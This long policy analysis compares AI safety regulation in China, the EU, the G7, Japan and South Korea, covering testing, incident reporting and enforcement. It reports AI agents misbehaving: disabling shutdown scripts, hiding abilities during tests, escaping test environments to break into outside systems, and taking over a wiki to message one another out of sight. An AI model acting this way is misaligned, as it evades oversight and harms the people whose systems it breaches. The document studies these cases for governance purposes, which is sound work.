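The content rules also apply to training data. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must filter all its training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard they have to meet, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is formally a recommended standard, and CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers face intense competition and release new models quickly.

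### The turn to frontier risk

Under the CAC's guidance, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 kept the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content but added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the spread of open models, and a scheme for grading risks. In a commentary reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described a bigger change, a "major leap" in the framework's aim from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

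TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. Its preface says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will escape human control. The section on model risks lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. But the framework also makes promoting innovation the "first task" (第一要务).

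The most specific Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities come from outside the regulator. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and uncontrolled AI research. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. At a red line it should suspend deployment, development or both. The laboratory's first assessment found no model past a red line. By August 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

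New binding rules have mostly dealt with other matters. Measures on human-like AI companions, for example, took effect in July 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the measures make providers responsible for security from deployment to shutdown and forbid them from passing users' conversations to third parties.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments released ethics-review measures on 2 April, which matter more here because they concern research. b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces them in machine translation. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* summarised the draft as applying to scientific and technological work on AI within China that might threaten health, human dignity, the environment or public order. A laboratory that never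 launches a product would escape the Interim Measures but could still need an ethics review. But an institution's own committee normally carries out these reviews, so developers would often be reviewing their own work.

China still has no general AI law. In July the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree, and by October experts had produced drafts of their own.

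### Who has to report a dangerous ability

If a Chinese developer finds in an internal test that its model can plan and carry out a cyberattack, the Interim Measures do not require it to tell anyone. Article 14 requires providers to report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the "relevant departments in charge". Article 19 requires them to explain their models, algorithms and training data to inspectors, but only when asked. The self-assessment sent to the CAC covers the 31 risks, which do not include the ability to attack computer networks.

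The voluntary documents come somewhat closer. Article 21 of the 2021 norms encourages users who find safety flaws to give prompt feedback to "relevant subjects", which it does not define. Users usually know far less than the developer. TC260's first framework, in 2024, proposed a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share information on vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. The proposal resembles the sharing clauses in Russia's code and, like them, has no legal force.

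China has one advantage over Russia here. Article 19 forbids officials to leak commercial secrets they learn during an assessment or inspection, whereas Russia's code protects trade secrets by limiting what an outside assessor may see. A developer that trusted the Chinese rule could show an official how its model worked without fearing that a rival would learn the method. The CAC already receives documents from every company with a public chatbot, so it could add a question about dangerous capabilities to that filing without creating a new institution.

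### Does China control speech more tightly than capability?

Foreign analysts often make this claim, and it is largely right about the binding rules. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be "front and center" in official testing. Zou and Zhang, legal and communication scholars in Sydney and Beijing, also identify information content as a particular concern of the Interim Measures.

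The 90% pass mark is also a reasonable target for rude or biased answers, where each lapse does limited harm, but a very poor one for weapons. If a model gave usable instructions for a weapon in one attempt out of ten, a person who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting them (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65), assuming the attempts were independent and no filter caught the answer. A question bank would also miss a model that hid its abilities during tests, one of the behaviours TC260 now warns about.

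Controls on content and controls on capability overlap, though. Bomb-making instructions are evidence of a model's ability, but a tester could also mark them down as content that promotes terrorism or endangers people's health. Controls on speech can also become controls on capability, because officials who can already examine a model before launch and hold it back could fairly easily add tests for cyberattacks or biology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China already sees a "willingness to slow model releases" in Beijing, which she links to a view of AI competition as a decade-long contest.

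Two gaps would remain even with better tests. The first is the research exemption, which lets a company train a model of any capability, and use it to build the next one, without filing anything as long as the public has no access. On a plain reading, the Russian clause is similar in that it puts the use of AI under state control but not its creation. The second gap is open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers publish and which the CAC cannot recall by suspending a service. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip out such a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.

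### The debate in China and abroad

Some of the strongest Chinese warnings come from people close to the government. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. At the same conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for weapons. If they are right, the current filing process starts too late, because it begins when a company wants to launch.

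*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University, argues that ethical principles are fragile because they aren't binding, and that even turning them into law and engineering standards won't be enough for superintelligence. It proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, under which a system would suspend a conflict and refer it to humans for a decision. But such a contract only works if the machine keeps to it, and a superintelligence that reliably did so would already be under control.

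By contrast, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That is a reasonable way to allocate officials' attention if the forecast is right. The case for it looks weaker now that TC260 itself cites reports of models breaking out of test environments, and even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can still deserve early work. Most of the coding models the think tank tested also lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, which is a more immediate problem.

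In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, argues in an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that safeguards should become stricter as a project's risk rises and looser as it falls. Wen thinks this won't suppress innovation, since unsafe innovation does more damage. The approach depends on measuring risk before it materialises, which is where testing is weakest.

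Wen also answers the foreign complaint that China's frontier documents are only voluntary, arguing that regulators can judge companies against TC260's framework when supervising them, so a sensible company will comply anyway. This is plausible because the CAC can delay a launch without formally refusing it. But it strengthens another criticism, which Bit Wise heard from Chinese lawyers, that the procedure is too informal for one company's experience to be a good guide to another's. Wen describes three frameworks in three years as governance in "small, quick steps". Frequent revision makes sense for a list of risks, but it is harder to defend for tests that can keep a product off the market, because a company can't prepare without knowing what the testers will ask.

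## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like Russia's, but it tells companies how to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. It also directly addresses dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which China leaves mostly to voluntary documents. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to penalise companies that break the Act, and its first formal investigations may begin within weeks.

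### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents.

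A model belongs to the second group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules expected only 5 to 15 providers to have models in this group. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add capability tests.

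The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers, and the third applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that a company can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. Enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

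A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs, but must show in some other way that it meets them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with those duties.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission that the model will pass the threshold. The company must approve a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

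The framework describes when the company will run quick tests during training, which safeguards each level of capability requires, and who is responsible for managing risk. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level it has reached so far, and describe any influence that outsiders, including governments, have over the decision to go ahead.

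If a quick test halfway through training shows that a company's model finds software flaws much better than its predecessor, the company has reason to test more widely. It must carry out a full assessment before release in any case.

Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or public mental health. The chapter lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI, among the possible causes of loss of control, so signatories must examine recursive self-improvement, which Russia's code mentions only in a heading.

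To analyse each risk, the company writes scenarios for it, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Testers must get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and must reduce the chance that it hides its abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, which the chapter says is typically at least 20 business days. They must also vary the amount of computation used after training, which doesn't count towards the 10^25 threshold. A later increase in this computation can oblige the company to reassess the model.

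To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, the company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose the third tier for cyberattacks is breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and in tests the model manages every step but never the whole attack. The company must leave a safety margin for flawed tests, failing safeguards and later gains in capability, so it would be hard to justify leaving this model in the second tier. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

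To reduce the risk, the company might filter the model's answers, or open its cyber functions only to vetted security firms at first. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft by outsiders, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The protection must also cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. These security duties end once the company publishes the parameters, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

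**Reporting to the AI Office.** The company then writes a Model Report, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also covers how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

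Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than another model that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

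Our imagined company does all this, judges the risk acceptable with the cyber functions restricted, and releases the model. It needs nobody's permission.

### When something goes wrong

Three months later, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital supplier's network. Different harms have different deadlines for the first report to the AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
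|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If the company learns of the break-in on a Monday, it has until Saturday to report it. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the chapter, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

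The code requires less of companies after a near miss. If the agent had tried to enter the network and failed, the company would have had to consider the attempt in its own risk assessment and perhaps update its Model Report, but it would not have had to send a separate incident report. The AI Office might therefore have heard about the attempt late or only in passing.

### Sharing findings and keeping secrets

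Under the European code, developers report most of what they learn about dangerous AI to the AI Office, whereas Russia's code encourages developers to share such findings without specifying whom to tell. Signatories to the European code also recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and equipment with one another, and the importance of working with academics, civil society and the firms that build on their models. But these statements appear in the preamble, and no commitment obliges a developer to warn a competitor.

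The AI Office can also warn developers about risks itself. When signatories list the risks of a new model, they must consider relevant information that the office or its scientific advisers have passed on. For example, if a company states in its Model Report that a new training method has made its model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, the office could alert other developers to the problem without identifying the company or describing the method.

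Those advisers form a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

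The Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the office, and companies can leave sensitive commercial details out of the summaries they publish. Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. The European code mostly restricts what outside assessors may disclose, unlike Russia's code, which restricts what they may see. Signatories to the European code may not retaliate against researchers who test a released model in good faith, and normally may not delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

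A company may redact its Model Report where national security law requires it. Because most of the strongest developers are American, the US government could in principle use this exception to keep the AI Office from seeing the most alarming results.

### Who signed and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. It includes both frontier companies and much smaller ones, for which the safety chapter may never matter.

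Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach. xAI must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

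The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Lighter scrutiny and smaller fines are certainly an incentive to sign. But Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, and the duties Meta still has come from a law the EU passed before the code existed.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

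The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, evaluate it, and restrict its availability in the EU. Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

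Market restriction may be the more serious threat to a large company. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Office can ask a provider to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that this was one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a company could reply that it had fixed the fault or switched to another model. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify the safeguards they could demand, such as disconnecting a model from the internet until the company has solved the problem.

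The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. If 15 providers each update one Model Report every six months, the office will receive 30 updates a year in addition to reports on new models, and each may contain hundreds of test results.

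### The first cases and the research exemption

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

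The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the replies. Among other things, it wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU.

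The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation centred on "placing on the market", and that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer has not finished testing. Other lawyers have made the same point about these two cases.

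The Commission takes a wider view of providers' duties, and told Soares that they apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The sources behind the Bloomberg report suggested that this could be combined with the exemption if the offence were failing to assess risks properly during internal research, rather than doing the research itself.

The code partly supports the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to assess risks during development and to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to activities that the law leaves out. Although the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, this may not help the Commission much, since that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory rather than an accidental escape.

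A breach would be easier to prove if the agents ran on models already on sale, because the safety chapter assesses the risks of a model's versions together, including those with few or no safeguards. A company that tested such a version of a released product would find it harder to claim that the work was only research.

If the exemption covers everything before release, a company could train a powerful model, use it privately to build the next one, and have no obligations to the AI Office until it put a model on the market. China's chatbot rules have much the same gap. A ruling for the Commission would give it some control over recursive self-improvement while it is happening, but the Commission might still have no power over a developer with no product in Europe.

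### Objections and replies

**One objection is that the code costs too much to follow.** OpenAI, a signatory, has asked for rules that are flexible and proportionate. The safety chapter is long, and a company has to keep its documentation on a model for at least ten years after release. But the chapter applies to only a few providers, most of them rich, and smaller ones can write less detailed reports. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with what leading companies already did or promised, and found precedents for most of its measures. Companies can also use one set of paperwork for several governments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that draws on both the European chapter and California's law.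 xAI accepted the safety chapter but not the other two, which suggests that it found the safety chapter less objectionable.

The chapter is vague. It repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures, which it defines as measures that are suitable and necessary to achieve their purpose. Loose wording is defensible for test methods, which improve every few months, but it works less well for incident reports, because a company needs to know within days whether it has to file one.

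In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. This was a warning sign about loss of control, but it didn't clearly fit the code's categories of security breach or serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. American law didn't require disclosure (Fortune, 2026), so even the vague European rule may have had some effect.

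The chairs proposed reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. One of these revisions would be a good time to add a reporting category for agents that act outside their operator's control, whether or not they cause serious harm.

**Developers judge their own risks.** The company sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, picks the outside evaluators and decides whether the result is acceptable. Defenders can point out that the company knows the model best, and that the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can run its own evaluation. They can add that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products. These checks help, but they depend on the company sending in the evidence. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a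 library of software packages. A regulator with 36 evaluators will struggle to discover what a company leaves out.

**The code does not require official approval before a model is released.** China's internet regulator can hold back a chatbot until it is satisfied, though it tests mainly for forbidden content. The EU's AI Office receives a report with evidence about weapons and loss of control, but it may arrive on the day of release, when the company has already decided to go ahead. The argument for this arrangement is that requiring approval would delay every model, including harmless ones, and that such a small office would probably become a bottleneck. The Commission can still restrict a model later, which is a reasonable safeguard if the model runs on the company's own servers. It fails for an open-weight model, because people may have downloaded copies before officials have read the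 report.

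## The G7 code of conduct and the laws of Japan and South Korea

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a code of conduct in October 2023. Unlike the European code, which helps companies comply with a statute, the G7's code is not tied to one. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks that began that May under Japan's presidency of the group. Japan has since passed an AI law with no fines, and South Korea, which is not a G7 member, has passed one with very small fines.

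### Eleven actions for developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is meant for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", a class it leaves undefined. It lists eleven actions:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
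3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose risk-management policies.
6. Protect models and data from theft, including theft by insiders.
7. Mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
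10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, which is the most detailed, developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff. They should look for weapons risks, cyberattack abilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models, which is part of recursive self-improvement.

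Once a system is released, the code encourages developers to offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws in it, and to keep records of incidents. It also calls for a public report on each significant new release, with details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The fourth action resembles the sharing clauses in Russia's code but is more specific. It asks developers to share evaluation reports and information on security risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, academics and civil society. But they need to tell public authorities only "as appropriate", with no deadline. A company that found its model could write working cyberattacks might decide that telling a ministry was not appropriate, and it would be hard to show that the company had broken the code.

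The introduction contains a stricter rule, that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. It doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is substantial. The G7 seems to have regarded the code as a stopgap, since it asked organisations to follow the actions while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The G7 also promised tools to monitor compliance.

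### What companies tell the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released the monitoring tool 16 months later, in February 2025. It is a questionnaire, and its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD asks companies, among other things, how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development and, as a yes-or-no question, whether they use incident reports to find risks. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

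The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* site lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google reported in 2025, and an unnamed American entry for 2026 is probably Google's too. Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and all Chinese developers have never reported. The totals are a poor guide to how many frontier developers have reported, because they include organisations such as a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

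Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 that pledged at the launch to report. All 13 did so that year, though Amazon reported six months after the April closing date. In May 2026 more than 50 organisations pledged to complete a new version of the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them had a 2026 report listed by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD had encouraged them to report by 1 September but set no final deadline, so more may follow.

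The answers contain some useful information. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes evaluations of chemical, biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The fourth action calls for this kind of exchange. The OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

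Bogen and colleagues were less impressed by the first 24 reports. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies often failed to distinguish current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

Anthropic's report is an extreme example, because nearly every answer in it points to the company's Transparency Hub, which the company can rewrite at any time. Several answers also cite its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should grow with its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse its retreat, in a later version of the policy, from its commitments to pause. Readers of the 2025 report would have to find out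 about that change on their own.

The OECD does not review or verify what companies submit. Readers can therefore learn from a report that a company claims to test for cyberattack abilities, but not whether the tests were any good or whether the company acted on the results. Because the OECD publishes everything, it also forbids companies to include confidential information, so even an honest report would probably omit the most alarming findings.

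The new version has separate questions for companies that build models, those that build applications and those that use other people's systems, which should make reports easier to compare. It also covers AI agents. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies state which parts of a report outsiders had audited, who audited them and what they found. This would give readers more confidence in the reports than better questions would, but it might discourage companies from reporting. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed scoring the reports.

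### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and the law was fully in force by September. The Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies gives priority to developing and using AI. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the cabinet under the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. It also directs the government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms, through which the Hiroshima code can indirectly influence Japanese policy.

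Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. If someone uses AI in a way that harms people's rights, officials can study the case and give companies guidance or advice. They can't fine a company under this law for ignoring the advice, and they can't order it to withdraw a model. Other laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and crime, still apply.

The OECD's list is a rough test of how well this works. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japanese organisations, more than from any other country, and these included most of Japan's large telecommunications and electronics companies. France had none that year and ten in 2026, after the OECD launched the new questionnaire in Paris under France's G7 presidency. Government encouragement seems to get domestic companies to report. It may work less well on a foreign developer that has little to gain from a Japanese ministry's goodwill,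 which matters because Japan imports most of its strongest models.

### South Korea's duties above 10^26 FLOP

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for frontier AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. The European Union's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, but officials called South Korea's a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

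Article 32 contains the duties. A system has to meet three conditions before they apply, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train it
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights

The company must then find, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system. It must set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds time limits for reports. The law firm Shin & Kim describes the Act as applying when companies offer AI, so the duties may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

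"High-impact" AI, meaning systems used in ten sensitive sectors, has separate duties such as human oversight. One system could fall under both sets, as Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out. (The think tank gives the threshold as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The decree counts the total used in training.)

**It is unclear whether any model is subject to the Korean duties.** The Korean threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European one. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach it with about 1.1 trillion active parameters. In September 2025 the government said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard but that it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. The largest developers have trained several generations of models since then, and some have probably passed the threshold.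 But developers seldom publish their compute totals, and a model above the threshold must also meet the other two conditions before the duties apply. The ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets all three.

Under South Korea's law, the ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign AI company with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) may have to appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue, a thousandth of the European maximum of 3%.

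**Grace period.** For at least the first year, the ministry is postponing most investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the delay also covers corrective orders. The ministry will therefore step in mainly after someone has been hurt. That is a reasonable way to introduce labelling rules but a poor way to enforce duties meant to prevent disasters. The delay also means nobody can yet judge the law by its enforcement.

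Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and argues that the law burdens companies with paperwork instead of measuring how their systems perform. Min's opinion piece on the draft decree, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act is too weak. Both could be right, since a company can spend a lot of time on reports that give officials little power. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that it was unclear who had which duties, and that victims lacked a good way to seek redress when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident.

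### What the light approach gains

An advantage of a voluntary code is that it can be quick to write and update. The G7 finished its code five months after the Hiroshima summit, and the OECD could later add questions about AI agents without going through any parliament. But a voluntary scheme can also be slow, as the 16-month wait for a questionnaire shows.

A common code also gives governments and companies the same vocabulary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the wider G7 framework as a promising sign of international agreement on responsible development. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries in a group that supports the process. The reports can also help the companies that write them. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications relays feedback that the exercise improved coordination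 inside companies. Those companies had all volunteered, so they were more likely than most to find it worthwhile.

The risk of abuse is small, because an official who can only give advice can't keep a critic's chatbot off the market or delay a favoured company's rival. South Korea's ministry has somewhat more power, but it can only issue orders about breaches of the Act.

Countries behind the frontier also have an economic argument against slowing down. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, reported that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued in September that a leading country moderating its pace was quite different from a country slowing down while still catching up. Bae wanted to speed up research and industrial use while keeping effective safeguards. The ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won next year on AI performance and infrastructure and less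 than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The same ministry has to assess the safety results that companies submit.

### When a company finds something dangerous

Suppose a developer discovers, a week before launch, that its model can take over a power grid's control systems. It wants to launch anyway because a competitor is about to release something similar. Under the Hiroshima code, it should reduce the risk and share the finding, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. Japanese officials who heard about the plan could advise the company to wait. South Korea's ministry could order the company to correct a breach if the model met all three conditions and the company had neglected its duties. If the company had done the assessment, added a weak safeguard and submitted the results on time, the ministry would have to argue that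 the safeguard was inadequate. A $20,000 fine might not deter a large company from launching.

In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. OpenAI had been reporting to the OECD since 2025, and its second report appeared on 2 October, but the government still judged that the company had disclosed too little about the incident. According to 김, Australia now plans a law with independent evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a dedicated regulator. Voluntary disclosure did not fail completely, since OpenAI did notify the government. The case is better evidence for a legal duty to report specified information by set deadlines than for a power to block models.

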